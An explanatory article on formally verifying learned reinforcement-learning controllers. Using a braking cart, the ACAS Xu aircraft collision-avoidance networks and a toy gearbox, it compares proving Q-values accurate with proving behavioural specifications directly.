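# Verifying what a learned controller does: behavioural specifications and the limits of checking every state

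## How a learned controller turns values into actions

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly reads the state of a system and chooses what to do next. Thermostats, autopilots and the software that steers a warehouse robot are all controllers. Engineers write most controllers by hand, but a learned controller gets its behaviour from training. This is usually done by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. The result is often a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from these numbers what the controller will do in a situation it has not encountered. Verification is the attempt to prove that the controller meets a stated requirement, ideally before it goes into service.

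A learned controller computes numbers and then converts them into actions, so a proof can cover either the numbers or the actions. The difference between the two is important and depends on where the numbers come from.

### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines it using a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A state is a situation as the controller's variables describe it, and the state space is the set of all states. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A deterministic policy maps each state to an action, while a stochastic policy maps each state to probabilities of actions.

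Suppose a cart rolls along a straight track towards a wall. Its state has two variables, the distance to the wall in metres and the speed in metres per second. Once a second the controller either coasts or brakes. Coasting leaves the speed unchanged, while braking lowers it by 1 m/s before the cart moves. The reward is 1 point for every metre covered, but a second that ends at the wall scores only −100. The run ends when the cart stops or crashes.

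Later rewards count for less because a discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the shorter route has the higher value. With a factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts. The cart's factor is 0.9.

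When the cart is 3 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, coasting earns 2 points but leaves it 1 m from the wall, where even braking cannot prevent a crash, so the total is 2 + 0.9 × (−100) = −88. Braking earns 1 point, and the cart can then roll one more metre and stop short of the wall, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. From 4 m at the same speed, the totals are much closer, 2.9 for coasting and 2.71 for braking, because the cart can still stop in time either way.

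Each of these totals is the true optimal value of an action in a state: the discounted reward that follows if the controller takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Textbooks write it $Q^*(s,a)$, and it satisfies Bellman's equation, which is the cart's arithmetic in general form:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $s'$ the next state. The action gap is the difference in true value between the best action and the second-best. For the cart it is 0.19 at 4 m and 89.9 at 3 m.

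A controller in training has Q-values rather than $Q^*$ itself. Q-values are learned estimates of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. In Q-learning, a standard method, the learner takes a step and then moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted best estimate for the state where it landed. *Reward Machines* (2020) restates the classical guarantee that Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action converges to an optimal policy in the limit, as long as the learner visits every such pair infinitely often. No real training run meets that condition. When an approximating function replaces the table, the method may not converge even in the limit. Murphy describes a seven-state problem, with every reward zero, on which a closely related method makes the function's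 parameters grow without bound.

### From values to an action

The greedy action in a state is the one with the highest learned value, or Q-value. A controller that always takes the greedy action follows the policy $\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. In each state $s$, it computes $Q(s,a)$ for every action $a$ and takes the action with the largest value.

If a controller stores its values in a table, it chooses an action by looking them up. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, began as such a table, which Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) describe in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The state has seven variables, including the distance and angle to the other aircraft, the two speeds and the previous advisory. There are five actions: report that the aircraft is clear of conflict, or turn left or right, weakly or strongly. A grid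 over the seven variables has 120 million points, with five scores at each point, so the table holds 600 million scores. It takes up more than 2 GB, even after engineers thinned it by a factor of 180. Each additional variable multiplies the number of grid points. This exponential growth is known as state explosion, and it is as much a problem for verification as for storage.

Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores in about a thousandth of the storage space. The network takes the seven variables as inputs and has five outputs, one per advisory. The aircraft follows the advisory with the largest output.

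The controller is a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, which passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not (the "rectified linear" step). In a network for the cart, a unit that computes max(0, 2 × speed − distance) would output 0 when the cart is 4 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, and 1 at the same speed 3 m away, so it switches on as the wall gets close. The final layer combines such outputs into one number per action. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs, and several verification methods exploit this.

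Some controllers have no Q-values. Policy-based methods train the mapping from states to actions directly, so the controller outputs either action probabilities or a command such as a steering angle. Murphy notes that this makes continuous actions easy to handle, since the controller doesn't have to search for the largest of infinitely many Q-values. The ACAS network could also have worked this way, but *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) explains that it approximates the scores because ACAS X systems need them to choose the best action when several aircraft are nearby. The distinction matters less than one might expect for a proof about actions. For example, the policies in *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) output probabilities, and the paper defines a safe policy by its most probable action in each state.

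### Three numbers that share the name "value"

The claim that a controller's values are correct is ambiguous because "value" can mean the controller's output, the true optimal value, or an entry in a reference table.

The controller outputs the value its network computes. The true optimal value, $Q^*$, depends on the reward and discount factor that the designer chose. In Murphy's example of a small corridor with a reward at one end, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the direct route from the middle cell clearly better. With a factor of 1, both directions are worth the same because the agent eventually reaches the reward either way. Reference tables hold values computed beforehand, typically by dynamic programming, which solves Bellman's equation by repeated sweeps over a grid of states. These values can be exact at the grid points, given the model behind the table, but are approximations between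 those points.

Suppose the reference table for the cart at 2 m/s has entries only at whole metres, and a lookup uses the nearest entry. The cart and the network's outputs are invented.

| Distance | True optimal value (coast / brake) | Reference table (coast / brake) | Network output (coast / brake) | Network's greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2.90 / 2.71 | 2.90 / 2.71 | 2.75 / 2.80 | brake |
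| 3.4 m | 2.90 / 2.71 | −88 / 1.90 | −35 / 4.1 | brake |
| 3 m | −88 / 1.90 | −88 / 1.90 | −60 / 5 | brake |

At 4 m the network's error of no more than 0.15 is enough to change the action, while at 3 m it is off by 28 and the action is still right. At 3.4 m the table itself is wrong by about 91, because the lookup rounds to 3 m, where coasting is fatal, while a cart at 3.4 m can coast for a second and still stop. A network that matched the table exactly at 3.4 m would have the same error.

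Small action gaps are common in practice. Julian and colleagues report that in many ACAS Xu states the two best advisories have nearly the same score. When they trained a network on ordinary squared error, its scores were accurate, but where the table called for a turn the network gave the same advisory only 72–74% of the time. A modified error measure, with a heavier penalty for mistakes that push the best advisory down or the others up, raised this to 90–94%. (Both figures measure agreement with the table, not with the true optimum.)

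### Testing, proof and counterexamples

A behavioural specification states precisely which actions or outcomes are required or forbidden in which states. For example, a specification could require the cart to brake when it is moving at 2 m/s and is 3 m or less from the wall. The precondition is the set of inputs that the specification covers. The postcondition is what must be true of the output for all of those inputs, in this case that the Q-value of braking exceeds that of coasting.

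Testing runs the controller on only some of the states that satisfy the precondition. Suppose the cart's network gives coasting the highest value between 2.72 m and 2.77 m but nowhere else in the range. Tests at every tenth of a metre would pass. The NASA report *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017) repeats the old warning that tests can reveal bugs but cannot show that none are left. Verification has to account for every distance in the range. Here it would fail and return a counterexample such as 2.74 m, which satisfies the precondition but breaks the postcondition. An engineer can then run the controller on that state to confirm that it coasts.

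An exhaustive check covers every state in the stated range, either one by one or in regions. If the range contains few enough states to test them all, doing so is enough for a proof.

Many tools handle a region by computing an over-approximation, a set that is easier to compute than the true one and certain to contain it. Suppose that over some stretch of track the network's Q-value for braking exceeds the one for coasting by between 0.4 and 6, but the tool can establish only that the difference lies between −0.3 and 7. The tool cannot certify that braking always has the higher value, because its range includes negative numbers. It also cannot produce a counterexample, because none exists, so it returns "unknown".

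Such a tool is still sound, because it never certifies a false property, but it is not complete, because it may fail to reach an answer even with unlimited time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists Marabou, which turns the question into a system of logical constraints, as sound and complete, and PyRAT, which propagates over-approximations through the network, as sound only. Even a complete method may take too long to be practical, because the problem is NP-hard and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network.

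The cart's braking rule is an open-loop property because it concerns a single decision. "The cart never reaches the wall" is a closed-loop property because it concerns how the controller and its environment act on each other over time. (Marzari and colleagues call the two "step-wise" and "multi-step".) Proving an open-loop property does not prove a closed-loop one. Suppose someone has proved that the controller brakes whenever the wall is within 3 m, at any speed. At 4 m and 3 m/s the rule does not apply, and the controller lets the cart coast. A second later the cart is 1 m from the wall, still moving at 3 m/s. The controller now brakes, as proved, but too late to prevent a crash. If it had started braking one second earlier, the cart would have stopped 1 m from the wall.

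A closed-loop proof needs a plant model, a mathematical description of how the system under control (the "plant", or environment) responds to actions. Van Wesel and Goodloe note that without one, any action might lead to any state, so no sequence of actions is impossible. In their example of a toy automatic gearbox, the rule "never shift down in first gear" can be checked from the policy alone, but "never push the engine over 6,000 rpm" also depends on how the engine responds to a shift, so a proof of it is only as reliable as the engine model.

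### Why the controller has to stop learning

Verification here concerns a controller whose training has ended. Once its weights are frozen, a network always computes the same Q-values for a given state, so the greedy action is fixed and a proof about it stays true. Van Wesel and Goodloe observe that conventional verification methods all assume a fixed program. A controller satisfies this assumption if it learns during development and is then frozen, but not if it keeps learning in service.

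A learner commonly explores by taking a random action some small fraction of the time, to find out whether it is better than the action it currently rates highest, and a proof about greedy actions does not cover those steps. Updates are a bigger problem for the proof. In a table, an update changes one entry, and an engineer could recheck that one state. In a network, every state shares the same weights, so a correction after an experience at 6 m can shift the outputs at 3 m and turn a brake into a coast, in a state that the new training never visited. The earlier proof therefore holds only for the old weights.

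Anisimov and colleagues offer a partial solution to this problem. Their method starts from a list of states and the actions in each that could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. It then computes an interval around each weight of the trained network. Any network whose weights all lie within these intervals picks a safe greedy action in every listed state. Further training can use any gradient method, but after each update the method clips any weight that has left its interval back into it. In two small grid worlds, this preserved safety on the original task while the controller adapted to a new one. Elastic weight consolidation, an established technique that only penalises large changes to important weights, could lose the safe behaviour. The guarantee covers only the original task, so hazards that first appear in the new task need a separate proof.

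## Choosing between checking values and checking behaviour

An engineer with a frozen controller can either try to prove that its Q-values are close to the right ones, trusting that good actions will follow, or prove directly that its actions meet the specification. Proofs about actions are usually more practical, because nobody knows the right values for most systems, and because nearly right values guarantee less about the actions than one might expect. There are exceptions, and ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is used as an example in support of both approaches.

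### What a value check needs

A value check compares each Q-value with a reference and accepts it if the difference is within some tolerance. The obvious reference is $Q^*$, the true optimal value. One can work out $Q^*$ by hand for the cart, because the cart has two variables and two actions and responds to each action in a known way. Nobody can do this for most real systems. If somebody could, there would be little reason to train a controller, since taking the action with the highest $Q^*$ is already optimal.

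Singh and Yee proved the standard theorem on value errors in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994). Their bound depends on the largest error in the value estimate, and they acknowledge that computing this error requires the optimal values. They offer a substitute that engineers can compute by running one more sweep of dynamic programming over all the states and recording the largest change, $\delta$, in any state's value. The error is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ for a discount factor of 0.99.

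However, the sweep has to cover every state, and it needs the rewards and transition probabilities. Checking values instead of actions therefore still requires an exhaustive check, and it requires a plant model as well. Without a model, an engineer can only estimate $\delta$ from samples.

In *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho (2023) propose monitoring the value estimate during training instead. Their monitor records every transition the learner experiences and estimates the transition probabilities, the rewards and the value of the current policy from them. It then calculates how far the shortage of data has probably shifted that value (the bias) and how widely the value might scatter (the variance). Once both are small in every state, the monitor reports that the agent has learned its environment well enough.

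The example is an imaginary police department that sends a patrol car to the docks, the slums or the bus station every hour from midnight to six. The hour and the location make up the state, so there are 18 states and, with three possible destinations, 54 state-action pairs. The illustrative thresholds are 5% of the estimated value for the bias and 2% for the standard deviation. Because the example is a simulation, the estimates can be checked against the true values. When the monitor reported success, the real error was smaller than the estimated bias.

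The calculation works only if the learner has visited every state-action pair at least once, and until then the monitor returns "unverified". Visiting every pair is easy when there are 54. The ACAS Xu table has 600 million, and a controller with continuous inputs has infinitely many. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho say their approach cannot yet cover continuous states.

A settled value estimate also doesn't imply a good policy, since a learner can estimate a bad policy's value very accurately. Another monitor therefore compares the current policy with an estimate of the best one. In the patrol example, it requires the ratio of the two values to have a lower bound of at least 50% and an upper bound of at least 70%. These bounds come from 95% confidence intervals and assume normally distributed estimates, so they fall well short of a proof. They could help someone decide when to stop training,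 but they would not establish that the patrol car never goes to a particular place at a particular hour. Anyone could check that by reading the policy's 18 entries.

Van Wesel and Goodloe are sceptical about measuring convergence at all. Engineers commonly track the total reward over the last few runs, but this only estimates convergence, and a learner adapting correctly to a changed environment can appear to be diverging.

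### How much damage a value error can do

Suppose that an engineer does somehow know that every Q-value is within $e$ of the optimum. Let $a$ be the best action in some state $s$ and $b$ the greedy action. The controller chose $b$, so $Q(s,b) \ge Q(s,a)$. The learned value of $a$ is at least $Q^*(s,a) - e$, and the learned value of $b$ is at most $Q^*(s,b) + e$. Together these give

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b) \le 2e.$$

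The greedy action is therefore at most $2e$ worse than the best one. If the action gap in the state exceeds $2e$, every other action is more than $2e$ worse than the best, so the greedy action must be the best one. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* expresses this condition as an error smaller than half the gap.

In the cart example, the accuracy required of the values varies greatly from state to state. At 3 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the gap is 89.9, so any values within 44.9 of the truth make the cart brake. This is why the network in the earlier example could be off by 28 there and still brake. At 4 m, the gap is 0.19, and the values have to be within 0.095. A single tolerance strict enough for both states would reject the network for its values at 3 m, even though it correctly brakes there.

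The same inequality limits the total loss. Write $L(s)$ for the difference between the value of acting optimally from $s$ and the value of following the greedy policy from $s$. Part of this loss comes from taking $b$ now instead of $a$, which costs at most $2e$. The rest comes from continuing with the greedy policy afterwards, which costs at most $\gamma L_{\max}$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest loss from any state. Hence $L_{\max} \le 2e + \gamma L_{\max}$, and so

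$$L_{\max} \le \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is Singh and Yee's bound for Q-values, which *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) restates in nearly this form. With $e = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most 100.

Whether a loss of 100 is large depends on the scale of the rewards. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, no policy can be worth more than 100 in total, so an error of 0.5, half a percent of that maximum, can be enough to lose everything. This can happen to a controller with a single state and two actions, where working earns 1 point per step and idling earns nothing. Always working is worth 100, and idling once and then working forever is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the action gap is 1. If the learned value of both actions is 99.5, each is off by only 0.5, but a controller that breaks the tie in favour of idling will idle on every step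 and never earn a point.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a version of the bound for state values, $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, and notes that it allows a 1% error to become a 198% loss. The survey calls this "pessimistic but finite", which seems fair. Singh and Yee wanted to rule out arbitrarily bad performance from small errors, and they did, but the bound is much less useful as an acceptance test for a controller.

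Policies often do better than the bound in practice, and Farahmand set out to explain why learners often perform almost optimally while their values are still far off. In one example, a random walk along a chain of 500 states with a discount factor of 0.95, the loss shrank roughly as the 1.85th power of the value error, so a tenfold drop in error cut the loss about seventyfold. Most states in this problem have a large action gap, and once the error in such a state is below half the gap, reducing it further doesn't change which action is chosen.

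Farahmand proved a version of this for problems with two actions. If the share of states with an action gap below $t$ is at most proportional to $t^{\zeta}$, the average loss is at most proportional to $e^{1+\zeta}$. A larger $\zeta$ means fewer states with small gaps. However, the theorem bounds only the average loss, and the states that matter for verification are the few where the gap is small or the network's error is unusually large. Using the gap condition to certify those states would require knowing their gaps, which again requires knowing $Q^*$.

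### Small errors that matter and large ones that don't

Two networks might estimate the values of actions A and B in a state where the true values are 10.0 for A and 9.9 for B.

| | Action A | Action B | Largest error | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimal value | 10.0 | 9.9 | | A |
| Network 1 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.1 | B |
| Network 2 | 60.0 | 59.9 | 50 | A |

A value check with a tolerance of 1 would accept Network 1 and reject Network 2, although only Network 2 takes the best action. Network 2's errors are very large, but they are the same for both actions, so they cancel when the two values are compared. To guarantee that a network takes action A, the tolerance would have to be below 0.05.

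Network 1's mistake hardly matters in terms of reward, because B is only 0.1 worse. But the reward is a designer's summary of what is desirable, and the specification may forbid B whatever the size of the gap.

A controller with exact values can still choose a forbidden action. Suppose the cart's designer scores a second that ends at the wall as 0 points instead of −100. From 3 m at 2 m/s, coasting now earns 2 points before an unavoidable crash that scores 0, while braking still earns 1.9. The optimal policy is therefore to crash, and a network with perfect values would pass any value check and hit the wall. Singh and Yee also warn that when a task's only objective is to reach a goal, a policy that never reaches it may have almost the same value as one that goes straight there, if the discount factor is small enough.

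### The ACAS Xu table and its compression

ACAS Xu is the best-documented case of engineers having to choose between accurate values and accurate actions. Its designers had computed the whole table of values by dynamic programming before anyone trained a network, so they had a reference for the network's values. Each entry in the table describes an encounter with one other aircraft, the intruder, using seven variables: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

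The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Even the thinned version, at more than 2 GB, was far too big for older certified avionics, which Julian and colleagues estimated could hold about 120 MB. They first tried two simpler methods, linear regression and decision trees. Linear regression had a typical error of 17.9, about the same as the spread of the scores, so it was useless. Decision trees of up to 100 MB chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states. A neural network with six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters needed only 2.4 MB, had a typical error of 0.92 and differed from the table in 2% of states.

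The team trained this network with the modified error measure described earlier (an asymmetric loss), which had raised agreement on turn advisories from 72–74% to 90–94%. Its extra penalty is four times as large for the best advisory as for any other, to balance the four other advisories in each state. Any remaining errors then tend to raise the best advisory's score and lower the others, which leaves the choice unchanged.

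These percentages measure agreement with the table, not safety. Julian and colleagues also ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, and the network had a near mid-air collision in about 1.27 of every 10,000, compared with 1.55 for the table. They attribute the improvement to the network interpolating smoothly between grid points, whereas the table jumps from one to the next. But the single network took 50 times as long as a lookup, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. The first set of small networks had 1.85 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for an updated table. Two changes to the training reduced the networks' rate to 1.45. These simulations give estimates for a particular mix of encounters and prove nothing about any single state, but they show that disagreeing with the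 table can make a controller better or worse.

An overall agreement rate can also mislead, because in most states the right advisory is to do nothing. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the widely used small networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the tables reported the aircraft clear of conflict, but in only 57–70% of states where the tables advised a turn.

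That is far below the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues reported, and part of the difference may come from the tables. The tables in the 2026 comparison have ten settings for the time to loss of vertical separation, while the 45 networks imply nine, so the networks were probably trained on a different version. If so, the low figures partly reflect the change of tables, which is a risk in any check of this kind.

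Boniol and colleagues also compressed each of five 944 MB tables to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without changing the advisory in any state. They used binary decision diagrams, a kind of flowchart that tests the bits of the state and merges branches that lead to the same results.

Because the diagrams are exact, the team could use them to test the tables against ten standard safety properties that earlier researchers had written for the networks. Four of the ten failed on at least one table, and the counterexamples were actual table entries. Earlier work had proved some of these four properties for a number of the networks. A network that matched the failing tables perfectly would violate the same properties, so accuracy against the tables could not have established them.

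### Comparing the outputs with each other

For a controller that takes the greedy action, a behavioural specification only has to compare outputs with one another. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, make this the basis of their method. Earlier verification tools mostly asked whether a single output stays in a given range, for example whether a motor's speed ever exceeds a limit. For networks that choose among actions, they write, "we are not interested in the absolute value that each output node assumes". What they want to know is whether one output is lower than another. Their properties therefore give each input a range and rank two of the outputs. In the notation used so far, such a property is

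$$Q(s,i) < Q(s,j) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in } P,$$

where the precondition $P$ contains the states whose variables all lie in their stated ranges. In those states action $i$ must score lower than action $j$, and so the controller cannot choose $i$.

Checking behaviour removes the need for a reference. An engineer can check that the cart brakes when it is within 3 m of the wall using only the network and the rule, without knowing that braking at 3 m is worth 1.9 or choosing a tolerance. The check also gives the right answer for the two networks in the table above. If the specification forbids B, Network 1 fails and Network 2 passes.

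Checking behaviour can still be hard. Suppose that over some stretch of track the score for coasting ranges from −60 to 3 and the score for braking ranges from 2 to 5. Because the ranges overlap, the verifier can't conclude from them that braking scores higher at every point, even if it does. Corsi and colleagues split the stretch into smaller pieces until the ranges no longer overlap or they find a counterexample, and the number of pieces can grow very large. Leaving out the reference makes the property easier to state, but the verifier still has to cover all the states it applies to.

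### When the scores themselves matter

The argument so far assumes that the controller reads one state, computes the scores and takes the action with the highest. ACAS Xu does more than that. Its sensors are imperfect, so it works with several possible states, each with a weight that reflects how likely it is. It then takes the action with the best weighted average score:

$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_i b(s_i)\,Q(s_i,a),$$

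where $b(s_i)$ is the weight of the $i$-th possible state. Under this rule a controller can have the right greedy action in every individual state and still choose badly.

Suppose the cart is moving at 2 m/s and, given its sensor reading, the wall is 4 m away with 95% probability or 3 m away with 5% probability. The network's outputs are invented.

| | Score at 4 m | Score at 3 m | Weighted average |
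|---|---|---|---|
| True value, coast | 2.90 | −88 | −1.6 |
| True value, brake | 2.71 | 1.90 | 2.7 |
| Network, coast | 5 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Network, brake | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

The network correctly coasts at 4 m and brakes at 3 m, so it would pass a check of its greedy actions in those two states. But its values understate how bad a crash would be, so when the state is uncertain it coasts, with a 5% chance of hitting the wall. It would brake if it used the true values.

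A bound on the values does carry over to this situation. If every score is within $e$ of its true value, any weighted average of the scores is within $e$ of the true average, because the weights add up to 1. The gap condition then applies to the averages, so the controller is certain to choose as it would with the true scores wherever the two best true averages differ by more than $2e$.

Encounters with several intruders raise the same issue. Julian and colleagues describe two ways to handle them, both of which start by computing the scores for each intruder separately. The system can then consider only the worst-case intruder, or it can add up each action's scores across all the intruders. With $n$ intruders, each sum may be off by as much as $ne$. ACAS Xu has to handle up to 30 intruders, and with 30 the best two sums would have to differ by more than $60e$ to make the choice certain.

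One could instead verify the system's behaviour, meaning the final decision after averaging and adding. In principle this is the better target, because the aircraft follows the final advisory. But each additional intruder adds five variables, so an encounter with two intruders has twelve, and state explosion quickly becomes a problem. Guaranteeing properties of the scores for one intruder takes less computation, and engineers can reuse the guarantee for any number of intruders.

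This need for scores is why Julian and colleagues decided against training their network as a classifier, which would have reproduced the advisories well but lost the scores. The exact diagrams of Boniol and colleagues also store only the advisory for each state, not the scores, so they work for a single intruder but cannot directly handle several. The team estimates that including the minimum cost values would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

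The asymmetric loss also made the network's advisories harder for designers to adjust. ACAS Xu adjusts its scores in operation, and designers use these adjustments to tune the system. For example, it lowers the score for "clear of conflict" just after a strong turn so that an alert doesn't end too early. The asymmetric loss had widened the gap between the best score and the next, so adjustments that changed the table's advisories often failed to change the network's. The team solved this by applying the adjustments before training and using the resulting advisories as the training target.

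### Checking a network against a trusted table

A value check is feasible when someone already has a table they trust and wants a network only to save space. The table then provides a reference value at every grid point, and the remaining problem is to control the error between the points.

Aviation engineers worked on this problem well before the recent interest in learned controllers. Van Wesel and Goodloe cite a proposal by the companies Goodrich and Barron Associates to replace large lookup tables in aircraft fuel-measurement systems with neural networks. *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) presents a deterministic method for checking a network against the mapping it approximates. The patent *EP 1250648 B1* (2003) covers a method of this kind, with fuel gauging as its example. *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*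 (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002) extends the approach to networks built from polynomials and describes a software tool based on it that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then qualifying.

The method relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If the constant is 3, moving the input by one unit moves the output by at most 3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fuel table has an entry for every centimetre of fuel height, and that the network's reading is within 0.5 kg of the table's at each entry. Suppose also that neither the network's reading nor the interpolated table's can change by more than 3 kg per centimetre. Every height is within half a centimetre of an entry. Over that distance each reading can change by at most 1.5 kg, so the gap between them can grow by at most 3 kg. The two readings are therefore within 3.5 kg of each other at every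 height, including those nobody tested. If they were also found to be within 0.5 kg at every millimetre, the bound would fall to 0.8 kg.

Checking values suits fuel measurement because a gauge only reports a quantity and doesn't choose among actions. If the reading is off by 50 kg, whoever uses it gets a number that is off by 50 kg. The behavioural specification for a gauge is a tolerance on that number, so checking the value also checks the behaviour.

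Collision avoidance is a harder case, partly because ACAS Xu reads its scores from the nearest grid point in the table. The scores therefore jump at the border between cells, but a ReLU network's outputs are continuous, so the network must be wrong by at least half the jump on one side or the other. Julian and colleagues found one band of states in which a special penalty lowered the score for "clear of conflict" by 15 or more compared with the states just outside. No continuous network can stay within 7.5 of the table along the edge of that band. They removed the penalty from the training data and used a formula to add it back to the network's output, which fixed that jump but not the smaller ones between ordinary cells.

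Some later proposals change the controller to make the comparison easier. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) rounds the network's inputs to a finite grid that includes the table's own points, so a program can try every possible input. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* aims to compress the tables into networks while preserving safety and giving regulators adequate grounds for approval, and proposes a hybrid of learned and conventional parts. Boniol and colleagues describe the general idea, known as a safety net. The system keeps the parts of the original table where the network is unreliable and uses them instead of the network's answer. This restores the table's advisories in those places but uses up much of the space that the network saved. By their account, the networks for one table take up about 0.5 MB, or at least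 65 MB with a safety net.

The trusted reference can also be another network. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) compresses ACAS Xu networks with six hidden layers of 50 units into networks with two layers of 10, and computes a guaranteed bound on how far the outputs of the two can differ. It then enlarges the set of forbidden outputs by this bound and verifies that the small network stays out of it. If it does, the large network must stay out of the original set, so the bound on values transfers a proof about behaviour from a network that is easy to verify to one that is not. Checking one property on 27 networks this way took much less time than checking the full-sized networks directly.

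### What a behavioural proof takes from its specification

Comparing a controller with a table of values checks it at every grid point, including in situations that nobody thought to write a rule about. A behavioural proof covers only the states in its precondition. If an engineer proves that the cart brakes when it is within 3 m of the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the cart could still accelerate towards the wall at every other speed.

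Van Wesel and Goodloe observe that getting a correct formal specification is often the hardest part of applying formal methods to large industrial systems. One of their examples, the requirement that an agent "should not behave erratically", is too vague to prove. An engineer could replace it with something precise, such as a ban on shifting gear twice in a row, but that would not cover other kinds of erratic behaviour. Learning makes the problem worse because learners are known for finding solutions that no human would have considered, which are the ones a specification's author is least likely to have ruled out.

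A specification can also be wrong about the states it does cover. Four of the ten ACAS Xu properties failed on the tables. The tables may give bad advice in those states, or the properties, which express a general idea of sensible flying, may forbid manoeuvres that the dynamic programming rightly selected. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the operational requirements should be the ground truth. A verifier can find the states where the two conflict, but an expert in collision avoidance has to decide which to change.

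## Writing the behavioural specification

A requirement usually begins as a sentence, such as "the gearbox should not shift too quickly". A verification tool needs a formula in which every term refers to something the tool can compute: a state variable, a network output or a step in time. The form of the requirement also determines whether the engineer can check it with the trained controller alone or also needs a plant model.

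### A gearbox with eight requirements

The toy automatic gearbox in van Wesel and Goodloe's NASA report shows how much this varies within one small system. The controller learns by Q-learning, and its state has three variables: the car's speed, the engine speed in units of 500 rpm (both apparently whole numbers) and the gear. It can shift up, shift down or stay in gear. In training it gets a large reward for reaching 30 m/s, divided by the time it took. It gets a large penalty if it has not reached that speed after 40 seconds, or if it does something that would break the gearbox, such as shifting down at high engine speed.

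| | Requirement | Form | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Does not shift down in first gear | Forbidden action | The policy alone |
| R2 | Does not shift up in fifth gear | Forbidden action | The policy alone |
| R3 | Does not cause the engine to exceed 6,000 rpm | Limit on the result of actions | A plant model |
| R4 | Does not cause the engine to drop below 1,000 rpm, except in first gear | Limit on the result of actions | A plant model |
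| R5 | Does not shift twice in a row | Forbidden sequence | A runtime monitor or a plant model |
| R6 | Does not shift too quickly | Forbidden sequence | A runtime monitor or a plant model |
| R7 | Learning converges | Property of the learning algorithm | A mathematical proof |
| R8 | The rate of convergence has a bound | Property of the learning algorithm | A mathematical proof |

R7 and R8 concern the training method rather than what the gearbox does, so they are not behavioural requirements. R8 also lacks a number, so nobody could check it as it stands. Van Wesel and Goodloe propose checking R1 and R2 while the car is running, because their gearbox keeps learning. If the controller is frozen, one check before it enters service is enough.

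The specification also assumes that the car moves forward on slopes of at most 20%, the engine can handle 1,000 to 6,000 rpm, and the sensors are accurate to within 5%. A proof doesn't cover a car on a steeper slope. The sensor assumption also changes the numbers in the formula, because a reading of 5,800 rpm can come from an engine that is already above 6,000. A rule about readings would therefore have to set its limit at about 5,700.

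### Five forms of requirement

R1 is the simplest form, a forbidden action in a set of states:

$$\text{gear}(s) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s) \neq \text{down}$$

A program can check that the policy never shifts down from gear 1 by looking up its action in every state with the gear at 1. The check needs no plant model, because what happens after the action doesn't matter. If the policy outputs probabilities, the rule has to specify whether shifting down must have probability zero or merely must not be the most probable action.

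With continuous inputs, nobody can list the states, so the property ranks the network's outputs over an input region, as Corsi and colleagues' properties do. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that reads distances from a laser scanner and can go forward, left or right. The precondition takes a typical reading for an obstacle straight ahead and includes every reading that differs from it by no more than the sensor noise. The postcondition is

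$$\max(y_{\text{left}},\, y_{\text{right}}) > y_{\text{forward}}.$$

This rules out going forward and leaves the choice between left and right open. It needs no plant model either.

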